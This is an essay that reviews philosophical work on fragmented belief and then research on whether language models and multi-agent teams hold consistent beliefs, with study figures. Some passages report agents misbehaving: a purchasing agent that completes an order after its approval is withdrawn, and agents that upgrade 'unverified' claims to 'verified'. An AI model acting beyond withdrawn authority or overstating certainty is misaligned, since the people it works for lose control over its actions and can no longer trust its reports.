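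It is harder to rule out a single body of belief that is difficult to search. Elga and Rayo compare this to a printed telephone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. Hackers in the early 1980s therefore prized reverse telephone books, which had the same listings in order of number. The ordinary book still contains one body of information, even though it is useful for only one of these purposes.

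The argument therefore works only if "a single body of belief" means one that is fully available all the time, which is how Egan defines it. But then the argument shows only that some of a person's information is unavailable for some purposes, not that the mind stores beliefs in separate places.

### Why separation might help a believer

In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argued that even a believer with unlimited processing power could be better off with fragments, depending on how its senses form beliefs. If he is right, fragments can be useful for reasons other than limited memory and attention.

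Suppose the senses produce beliefs automatically, before the believer can check them, and some of these beliefs are false. In a single body of belief, a false belief can immediately affect every inference and action it is relevant to. If it enters a separate fragment, it affects fewer inferences and actions, and a better-supported belief that contradicts it can survive in another fragment. For example, a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. If seeing the stick automatically produced the belief that it was bent, a unified believer might have to revise what they knew about sticks or water, while a fragmented believer could keep that knowledge and use it later.

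The argument depends on belief being automatic. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that it is, and that people generally believe what others tell them even when they know it is false. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, call this the best available account of the evidence but admit it is still controversial. If people can notice that the stick looks bent without believing that it is, they have no false belief to isolate.

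Separation also has a drawback, because whatever stops a false belief from spreading can also stop a correction. Egan compares a fragmented believer with how the same person would be if unified, holding the poorly supported belief throughout their thinking. He does not claim that fragmentation is better than having reliable senses or being able to check each belief before accepting it.

### Fragments as structures in memory

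Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the stronger claim that fragments are real structures in memory that a person can access independently. In their theory, a contradiction within one fragment triggers a process that removes the contradiction, but a contradiction between fragments need not. Updating normally changes one fragment at a time. A person can hold copies of the same belief in several fragments, and beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change.

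Their first piece of evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. Experimenters then ring the bell without food in a second room until the dog stops salivating. When they take the dog back to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. The effect also occurs in humans, and it can survive as many as 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the original association survives in a fragment that stays inactive in the second room. But the dog may have learned that the bell means food in the first room and not in the second. That would be consistent and true, and it would need only one body of belief.

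An experiment by the psychologists Johnson and Seifert (1994) is more persuasive. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to these materials in their answers. Asked what caused the toxic fumes, for example, one participant answered "Burning paint." Yet more than 90% also remembered the correction when asked about it. The same people relied on the false claim for some questions and the correction for others. This is what the fragment theory predicts, though a single memory store might give similar results if a question about fumes reminds people more of paint than of a correction.

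Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people twice for figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, and the improvement was larger when three weeks passed between the guesses. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if people could use all their information the first time, a second guess would only add error, so the two guesses probably came from different fragments.

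This evidence is weaker, because averaging also reduces random error. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and someone guesses 24% and later 38%. The average, 31%, is closer than either guess, and this could happen even if both were random variations on one underlying estimate. The longer delay may help simply because people forget their first guess and are less likely to repeat its error.

### Do fragments explain anything?

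Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the behaviour that philosophers use them to explain. Under one rule, a person who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. If "active" just means "guiding behaviour", this rule amounts to the claim that people act as if p is true when they are disposed to act as if p is true. Such a theory can fit any behaviour. For example, if someone gave different directions on Tuesdays, we could add a fragment that is active only on Tuesdays.

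Under a weaker rule, someone who believes p acts as if p is true in at least some circumstances. Norby objects that this also applies to people who don't believe p. Suppose a woman says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat," and her listener knows that the tooth isn't gold. To avoid interrupting her, he may go along with the description and act as if the tooth is gold during that conversation, without believing it.

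One could reply that the listener would correct the description if anything depended on it, whereas Lewis would presumably have defended his directions sincerely. Norby doubts that adding such conditions would capture what is special about belief, which is normally thought to guide behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. But he admits that the ordinary view seems to offer no account of people in Lewis's position.

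*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents a similar worry as a dilemma: fragments risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Elga and Rayo try to avoid the first problem by limiting the number of rows in a table. A table with a separate row for every action would only list the actions. But if two rows account for all of the witness's line-ups and sketches, someone who has seen a few of her choices can predict the rest. Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows correspond to separate parts of the brain, so findings about memory can't easily refute their account. Egan agrees that some possible behaviour has to count against any account of this kind, and he calls the question of where to set the limits urgent.

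Norby replies that psychologists can discover which cues bring back which beliefs, and that once they have, the word "fragment" adds nothing. He also doubts that fragments match the known divisions of memory. Knowledge of animals, for example, seems to depend on a different memory system from knowledge of tools. But a picture of an octopus can bring back someone's beliefs about octopuses without bringing back their beliefs about spiders, so the boundary between these two fragments would fall within a single memory system.

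The octopus example shows that fragments are not the same as these large memory systems, but it does not refute Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who expect the boundaries between fragments to follow the places and situations in which people learned things. Fragments could also add something to a list of cues if people recall beliefs in groups. Suppose that remembering one thing from a meeting makes a person quicker to recall everything else they learned there. Researchers could then use the group to predict effects they have not yet tested for each belief separately. If every belief has its own unrelated set of cues, Norby is right that a list of cues is enough.

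### Storage or processing

Stalnaker described a machine that shows how information can be present in a system and still be unusable. Each of its two components receives a whole number and works out whether it is odd or even. Together they have enough information to settle whether the sum is even, but the machine cannot use that information until an engineer adds a third component that compares their outputs. Stalnaker took this as an example of fragmented information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that the example is instead about how the machine processes information, and that limits on processing can explain every case of this kind without dividing anyone's beliefs into fragments.

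The paper also develops an objection by earlier critics of Elga and Rayo. Suppose a student sees that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but does not notice that the first entails the third. If she can see both steps in the same choice condition, the credence function for that condition respects both, so it must also respect the entailment from the first to the third. The problem Elga and Rayo raise for a single credence function therefore recurs within one row of the table. Elga and Rayo could put the two steps in different rows, but this seems artificial if the student has both on the same page.

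A processing theory easily explains the student's case. The paper describes a machine that applies a rule of inference for a limited time and reports an entailment if it finds one. It has time for either step but not for both. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, makes a similar point about a chess player who doesn't see that a move will let his opponent checkmate him in two more moves. If someone explained the danger, he would already know every step. People can often put together two or three facts but not seven or eight, and Schwarz notes that the fragment models he knows of do not account for this. He thinks the wider problem is retrieving information in the form a task requires, which can fail for many reasons, including poor indexing.

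*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* applies the same criticism to Lewis. The fragment in which Nassau Street runs east-west and is parallel to the railway should also contain the belief that the railway does not run north-south. But Lewis may never have drawn that conclusion or acted on it, in which case the fragment contains a belief he did not have. In Egan's version of the story, when Lewis stood on Nassau Street, he would say that the railway ran parallel to it and would point across the street when asked for north. This is closer to what the fragment theory needs. Both versions go beyond what Lewis wrote, so the example cannot settle the matter.

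The processing view has more trouble explaining the two witnesses. Limited processing can explain why someone fails to reach a conclusion, but each witness confidently reaches two conflicting ones. A defender of the view could reply that each witness has conflicting information in memory and retrieves it in different ways for different tasks, but this is very close to a theory of fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum define separate stores partly by how a person can access them, and see no important difference between having two stores but opening only one at a time and having one store but reaching only half of it. They also admit they have no idea how to tell poor searching from poor organisation. Both theories may be partly right, since limited processing may explain why long chains of reasoning fail, and separate fragments may explain why people confidently reach conflicting conclusions.

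### What would count as a real fragment

A part of a mind is a fragment only if it guides what the whole system does at least some of the time; containing information is not enough. In the enlarged version of Stalnaker's machine, one component registers whether the first number is even, but the machine's output shows only whether the sum is even. That component is not a fragment, because its information never guides the machine's behaviour by itself.

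Researchers testing for fragmentation also have to specify the fragments in advance, because almost any set of conflicting answers would be consistent with some set of fragments chosen afterwards. *Fragmented and conflicted* (2023), a study of ordinary beliefs about vision, reports findings that are consistent with recent accounts of fragmentation, but that consistency is not enough on its own.

A theory of compartmentalised belief should predict, among other things, which beliefs belong together. If Lewis had the two fragments he described, he should have said on Nassau Street that the railway ran east-west, and near the railway that the street ran north-south. If he had given the same two directions in both places, his beliefs would still have been inconsistent, but the boundary between the fragments would have been in the wrong place, or there would have been no boundary.

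A theory should also predict what triggers a fragment, without using the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bendaña and Mandelbaum speculate that people file information mainly under the place where they learned it. If you learn a new word in a café called Bar Bert, you should recall it faster after a reminder of the café. They also predict that if a friend in a different café tells you some news about Bar Bert, you will file it under the other café. A later mention of Bar Bert should then bring back what you learned there, even if you learned more about the place from your friend.

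The remaining prediction is about where updating stops. Hupbach and colleagues (2008) had people memorise twenty everyday objects and later learn a second set. One group recalled the first session, then learned the second set in the same room. When they later tried to list the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first set when listing the second. Another group had no reminder and learned the second set in a different room. They made fewer of these mistakes, about equally in both directions.

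Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the reminder reopened the fragment for the first set, so the new objects went into it. A memory store that updates as a whole should not produce such one-sided mistakes. But the groups differed in both the reminder and the room, so the comparison can't show which was the trigger.

An experiment could distinguish fragmented belief from limited processing by independently varying where people answer a question and how long they have to think. Suppose people learn a correction in one room and then answer a question that requires two steps of reasoning from that correction. If they succeed in that room but fail in another, with the same wording and the same time to think, a boundary between fragments is a good explanation. If they fail equally in both rooms but succeed when given another minute, the problem is limited processing.

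## Whether one language model has one set of beliefs

Repeated tests of belief consistency are easier to run on language models than on people, who remember earlier attempts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model starts every new conversation in the same state and that researchers can inspect all of its internal activity. Researchers can ask one model the same question a thousand times, in any wording, and check whether the answers could come from a single set of beliefs. Before doing so, they need to decide what the beliefs are supposed to belong to.

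### Weights, instances, personas and mechanisms

A language model's beliefs could belong to its weights, which every copy of the model shares, or to a single instance, whose answers also depend on the text in its own context window.

Some philosophers prefer an intermediate option, the model while it has a particular persona, or character. If a user asks a model to play a medieval astronomer, it will explain that the sun goes round the earth, and it may use the same theory to plan an observation. This belief guides much of the model's behaviour while the role lasts, but the same weights produce the modern answer when the user ends the role-play. One could also look for beliefs in something smaller than an instance, such as a single mechanism inside the network.

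The choice affects what counts as a conflict within one believer. If beliefs belong to instances, the astronomer and a fresh instance disagree as two people might, but if beliefs belong to the weights, one believer holds both theories. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this measurable by testing how well one candidate's answers predict another's. They compared instances with weights, and the same method could compare personas.

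### Prediction or inner representation

According to one school of philosophy, a system has a set of beliefs and desires if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, nothing inside the system has to correspond to a particular belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal a language model's beliefs. Researchers can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also noted that models did no long-term planning and acted only through text. This objection is weaker now that agents carry out long tasks with files and tools, but the one about bets still applies to experiments with imaginary money.

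They recommended looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which would be a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and whose mark helps determine the output. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that tries to decode what the model believes from some of its internal activity, without access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

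| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. | It marks "Paris is in France" as false. |
| Coherence | It respects logic or probability, covers combinations of sentences, and survives rewording. | It marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false. |
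| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across different subjects. | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output. | Switching the mark from true to false makes no difference to what the model does. |

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Earlier researchers had trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because whether most Westerners believe a sentence can be nearly as consistent a property as whether it is true.

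Uniformity bears most directly on whether a model has one set of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models lack it, since the pattern of activity that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. They say a model that tracks truth in this piecemeal way has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They also admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience for researchers. A simple probe's failure to find a single code doesn't prove that a model's beliefs are divided, because a better decoder might find one.

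### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder took the behavioural approach. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were profiles of patients from a US health survey, who might or might not have chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

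Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of those formed four matched sets of three. In one set, for example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. The second said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three when the chance is above 20% and no when it is below.

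If a model has one degree of belief about a case, that number should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it z. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z / (1 − z)),

where pⱼ is the probability that the model says yes. The values αⱼ and βⱼ stay the same for every patient, and only z changes. Together they fix the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a larger βⱼ makes its answers change more sharply around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and βⱼ is 2. A model with z = 0.3 will say yes about 75% of the time, and one with z = 0.1 about 16% of the time.

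Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and two types of wording, then tested it on the remaining domain and wording.

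They also checked whether one hidden number per case was enough. Giving each case two did not improve the predictions. If the likelihood answers had come from one store of information and the decisions from another, each with its own mistakes, a second number should have helped. They also checked whether a model's decisions drew on information about true disease status that was missing from z. For highly capable models, very little such information remained, below 5% in relative terms.

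This is good evidence that the capable models did not have one opinion for stating probabilities and another for making decisions. It is weaker evidence against fragments in general. Every prompt about a patient supplied the same profile, concerned the same disease and asked the model to reason first, so little in the prompts would have led the model to draw on one body of information instead of another. By contrast, Egan's friend forgot about the power cut only after going upstairs to a different machine.

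A model can also do fairly well on the main test while giving conflicting answers, because its threshold differs between prompts. Weaker models used different thresholds for prompts that should have been equivalent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The model may have a single estimate that it converts inconsistently into numbers and choices. Its refusal could also be ordinary risk aversion. These framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

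### The same file, different conclusions

The same weights can produce different reasoning about the same patient, because a model generates text partly at random. Smolin and Wilder measured this variation in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. In each domain, each model wrote five independent pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases. The researchers then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

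Answers that followed the same reasoning tended to cluster. Shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in the probabilities a model gave for one case. For example, if the averages of the five branches had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers within each branch also had a standard deviation of 0.1, the shared reasoning would explain

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5

of the variance.

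The figure leaves out differences between patients, so it does not mean that half of what a model believes depends on luck. Evidence from one branch still helped predict the answers in another, though usually not as well as evidence from the same branch. So the weights give a model a general tendency, and each instance forms its own estimate. Two instances can reach different credences after reading the same file, so developers can't prevent disagreement just by giving every copy the same information.

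*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also suggests that an instance is more unified than the weights. It tested whether the probabilities that models state follow basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1 and that rewording a claim should not change its probability. Models often broke these rules when their answers came from separate conversations, but stronger models mostly followed them within one dialogue. An instance has an advantage because its earlier answers are in its context window, so it can make the next one consistent with them.

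Smolin and Wilder also used separate prompts, but their high scores are compatible with these failures. A model might give two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.52, which add up to more than 1, and still rank patients correctly from low to high risk.

### Bananas and books

A model may behave consistently even though different mechanisms produce its answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude uses different mechanisms to recall that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true.

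Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed the experiments with MIT Technology Review. He compared a model to a book in which the best food is pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. His answer to what the book really thinks was "It's a book!" He also described talking to Claude until it "wanders off" and something else is answering, which sounds like a change of persona.

The comparison to a book suits a model's weights better than it suits an instance. The weights are trained on text from a huge number of authors who disagree, and different prompts can bring out different opinions. But Smolin and Wilder learned a great deal about a capable model's decisions from one probability it stated, whereas a book's remark about pizza doesn't help predict its remark about pasta.

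The Decoder adds that the two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other". This is a stronger claim than saying they are different, and mechanisms in a language model have many ways to interact. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that some layers of a model process information at one position in the text, while others move it between positions. Herrmann and Levinstein note that everything relevant to the next word must reach the last layer at the last position. Mechanisms that start separately can therefore still affect the same output.

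The mechanism that completes a sentence and the one that judges whether it is true could also agree without any contact. Training presumably rewarded Claude both for completing "bananas are" with "yellow" and for judging the full sentence to be true. Similarly, two clocks set by the same radio signal show the same time, even though neither affects the other. Written reasoning can also link the two mechanisms, because once an instance has written that bananas are yellow, the sentence is available to every later step.

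If this is correct, the mechanisms are most likely to give conflicting answers about facts that appeared mainly in one form during training, or after a correction that changed only one of them. Researchers could test this by editing the mechanism that supplies the colour until the model calls bananas blue, then asking whether "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the model still said yes, the edit would not have reached the mechanism that judges the statement, as expected if the model's beliefs are fragmented. If it said no, it would make more sense to say that the model has one belief and two ways of using it.

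### Updating on evidence

A believer can also be inconsistent in how it responds to new information. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating a credence. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 4, which is a credence of about 0.43. If a model supplies those two inputs but answers 0.6 when someone asks for its new credence directly, its answers are inconsistent.

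In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence in several ways and measured inconsistencies in how they updated on it. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly.

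In the example, the evidence might really be six times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The correct credence would then be 0.6, and the direct answer would be better than the calculation. Something the model learned in training would have affected its direct answer but not its estimate of the likelihood ratio. That could be a sign that the model's beliefs are fragmented. But the model could also have one body of information that is easier to retrieve with some questions than with others, just as a telephone book is easier to search by name than by number.

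Another rule requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences they might have after learning something, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a medical test has a 40% chance of raising a credence to 0.6 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.1. The credence before the test should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a test based on this rule. It also notes that a decision-maker's beliefs can fit its decisions without obeying the laws of probability, so consistency between beliefs and actions needs a separate test.

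*From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, its beliefs drifted early in the sequence, although the only new text was its own previous answers. The model may have been treating those answers as evidence.

Larger and more capable models generally update their beliefs better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this trend in models from five families, all pretrained to predict text but not trained further. Without written reasoning, the models tested in *From Prompts to Posteriors* could not reliably work out even simple updates.

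### Betting against a forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that what models do can differ from what they state. The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. As a warm-up, each model had an imaginary $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the probability of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, so they could do this kind of task.

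Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence in an outcome, showed it the market's odds, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models were inconsistent in most cases. The bets were not random, however. When the researchers changed the rule for how a model should value its winnings, its choices of side under the two rules had a correlation of about 90%.

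The models might therefore have had one fragment for forecasting and another for betting. But the odds are also evidence, and a model may change its estimate after seeing them. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 70%, and the market price implies 40%. If it moves only part of the way towards the market, say to 55%, it should still bet on yes, because its estimate is above the market price. If it accepts the market's figure, it has no reason to prefer either side. It should bet on no only if its estimate falls below 40%. Averaging the two figures can't explain a bet on no, but reconsidering the question could. The model might also have mistaken the market's odds for advice about which side to choose. Asking for its probability again after it had seen the odds would help distinguish these explanations.

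In another experiment, the models could either answer a trivia question or use a search tool that they were told was reliable. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most had only a moderate tendency to do so, and in a few cases confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. Most were somewhat more willing to give up an answer when their confidence in it was low. GPT-4o and its smaller version did this best, although they had often bet against their own forecasts.

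A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Well-calibrated models were not much more likely to act on their confidence. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistent action was only 0.17. Consistent action correlated more strongly with task performance, at 0.51. Smolin and Wilder found a much clearer link between capability and coherence, but they used newer models and let each type of decision have its own threshold, whereas the market's odds fix the threshold for a bet.

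A model can act in a way that doesn't match its confidence without holding a second, conflicting belief. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that is 60% confident should decline, because answering has an expected value of −3.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often had useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalties were high. A habit of answering, perhaps from training, would explain this without any conflict between beliefs. Preferences can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to return to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones.

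### An agent that walks into walls

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity while it acted. The agent, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9 × 9 grid that it saw as text. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes decoded where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated

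belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

using the decoded beliefs for both expected values.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's actions and its decoded beliefs was 0.467 when it had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. For positions not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without giving it a clearer idea of where it was.

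The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of what the agent valued. If that estimate is wrong, sensible moves will look inconsistent with the agent's beliefs. The estimate predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions.

Direct questions avoid this problem. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about its current situation at many points in its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed in 682 places, but one or more of its six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of them. The model usually changed its preferred move without correcting a belief about the grid. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to go that way.

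The written reasoning had a much stronger influence. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of about 60% to 67% to the move that had followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid. Reasoning text can therefore help keep an instance consistent, but incorrect text can also override correct information in the same context window.

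### Fragments, noise or a changed belief

Repeating a question can help show why a model's answers are inconsistent. If the cause is noise, answers to one prompt will vary around a single average. If something in the text has changed the model's belief, the answers will shift after that text and stay shifted later in the conversation. If the model's beliefs are fragmented, two prompts that contain the same evidence will keep producing different averages, and each set of beliefs will guide the model's actions in different circumstances.

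| Finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probabilities vary after identical reasoning. | Noise |
| Probabilities cluster by the reasoning that came before them. | The text changed the instance's belief. |
| Weaker models use different thresholds for equivalent decisions. | One belief, converted into action in different ways |
| Models answer despite low confidence and high penalties. | A habit or preference |
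| Models bet against their own forecasts. | Either fragments or a belief that changed after the model saw the odds |
| Rule-of-thumb updates beat exact calculation. | Either fragments or one body of information that is hard to search |
| Claude uses two mechanisms for the colour of bananas. | Separate machinery, with no evidence yet of separate beliefs |

The collisions with walls may not show that the model has fragmented beliefs, even though it had the right information and acted against it. Okcu and colleagues asked their questions in separate runs from the moves, and three examples are too few to rule out chance. Repeating both the question and the move many times at the same position would show whether the disagreement persists.

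Even noise can create conflict between parts of a system. If one instance estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 10%, another estimates it at 30%, and each recommends screening above 20%, only the second will recommend it. Averaging many answers would give a more stable estimate, but some part of the system has to collect them.

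## Conflicting facts spread across several agents

In a team of agents, a lead agent usually collects the workers' answers. It can compare only what the workers send, and they send far less than they read. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes workers that may go through tens of thousands of tokens and often return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

### How dividing work separates facts

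Each worker decides what to leave out without access to the other workers' sources, so it may drop a figure that matters only because another worker has found a different one. Anthropic similarly warns that compaction can discard details "whose importance only becomes apparent later".

Shared memory lets every agent read the same notes, but it does not always prevent conflicts, because an agent can go on using an old version after somebody has corrected the record. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that receives notice that its approval has been withdrawn and completes the order anyway, even though the stored record is correct. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports that a summary written months ago can also override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves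 it more readily and nothing marks it as out of date.

Unsupported assumptions may be a more common problem than stale information. Annotators examined 360 recorded runs for Yu and colleagues and found that agents had mishandled shared information in 43. In 29 of those, an agent relied on an assumption that the evidence did not support. In eight, a claim gained certainty as it moved through the system, as when "unverified" becomes "verified". All other violations made up 10 of the 47 labels that the annotators assigned. Some of the runs came from a collection that contains only failed tasks, so 43 in 360 is not a general rate. A claim that gains certainty can create a conflict that is easy to overlook. If a worker agent is 60% sure of a figure and the lead agent records it as a fact, the two have different levels of confidence in the same claim.

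### The planted conflicts

Zhang and colleagues traced conflicting figures through teams of agents to see where they disappeared. They used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of long legal assignments, in which agents read folders of company documents and write a report on warning signs. For each task, the researchers chose five to seven figures that appeared repeatedly and changed some of the appearances, creating 73 conflicts in total. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anyone had altered the documents. A conflict counted as detected if the report described the discrepancy accurately and flagged it as something to be resolved. Another language model graded the reports.

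The study compared three policies. With no delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents itself, create workers, and give them overlapping assignments. With required delegation, the lead could not open any documents, and each worker read a share of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice under each policy, for 198 runs in total. Spending was about the same under all three policies.

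Each policy gave the models 438 chances to find a conflict (73 conflicts, three models, two runs).

| Share of the 438 cases | No delegation | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents between them read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The workers between them reported both figures | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The agent writing the report had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
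| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When agents had to delegate, they read the most conflicting pairs but flagged the fewest. Teams read both figures in 301 cases, but the workers passed both on in only 106 (35.2%). This loss at the hand-off is the clearest result because the researchers could trace the figures directly in the agents' messages.

The fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% came entirely from the two GPT models, which each dropped by 5.5 percentage points, while Haiku gained 2.1. Haiku had much more to gain from extra readers because, working alone, it had read both figures in only 21.2% of cases. Required delegation raised this to 65.8%.

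Separate contexts did not explain every missed conflict. Single agents read both figures in 220 cases but flagged only 71 conflicts. Even with both figures in its context, an agent could fail to compare them among everything else it had read.

All three models had their highest detection rate when delegation was optional. Haiku may have done better because it combined the workers' wider reading with its own access to the documents. It created workers in all 22 of its runs, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. The GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model the workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases. GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate still rose from 15.8% to 23.3%. Worker reports can hardly explain that rise, so it may be due to chance or another difference between the set-ups.

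### One reader or two

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the cases by which agents had handled the figures when delegation was required. They then looked at how often single agents had flagged the same conflicts.

| What happened under required delegation | Cases | Detection with required delegation | Detection by single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both figures | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
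| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| One contributor gave the lead both figures | 72 | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| The lead got them from different contributors | 35 | 17.1% | 28.6% |

A team did better than a single agent when one worker happened to read both figures, and worse when the figures went to different workers, partly because workers then omitted figures more often. They left out at least one figure in 73.2% of the cases where different workers had read them, compared with 50.5% where one worker had read both.

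The contrast between 72.2% and 17.1% probably overstates how bad leads are at comparing reports from different workers. A worker that passes on both figures may have noticed that they differ and may say so in its report. The lead then only has to repeat the warning, but when the figures arrive separately, it has to find the conflict itself. The numbers are also small. Leads flagged six of the 35 conflicts that reached them from different contributors, and single agents flagged ten of the same 35. The 190 cases where different workers read the figures are better evidence. Teams flagged 19 of those conflicts, and single agents flagged 36.

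The study has other limits, most of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Required delegation forced the lead to use workers, divided the documents between them, and kept the lead from reading any, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes made the results worse. All the conflicts were numerical. Several came from each set of documents, so the 438 cases are not independent. In at least three cases, the grader gave credit for a comparison other than the planted one. For GPT-5.6 Luna with required delegation, the researchers decided afterwards which stage of the work to grade.

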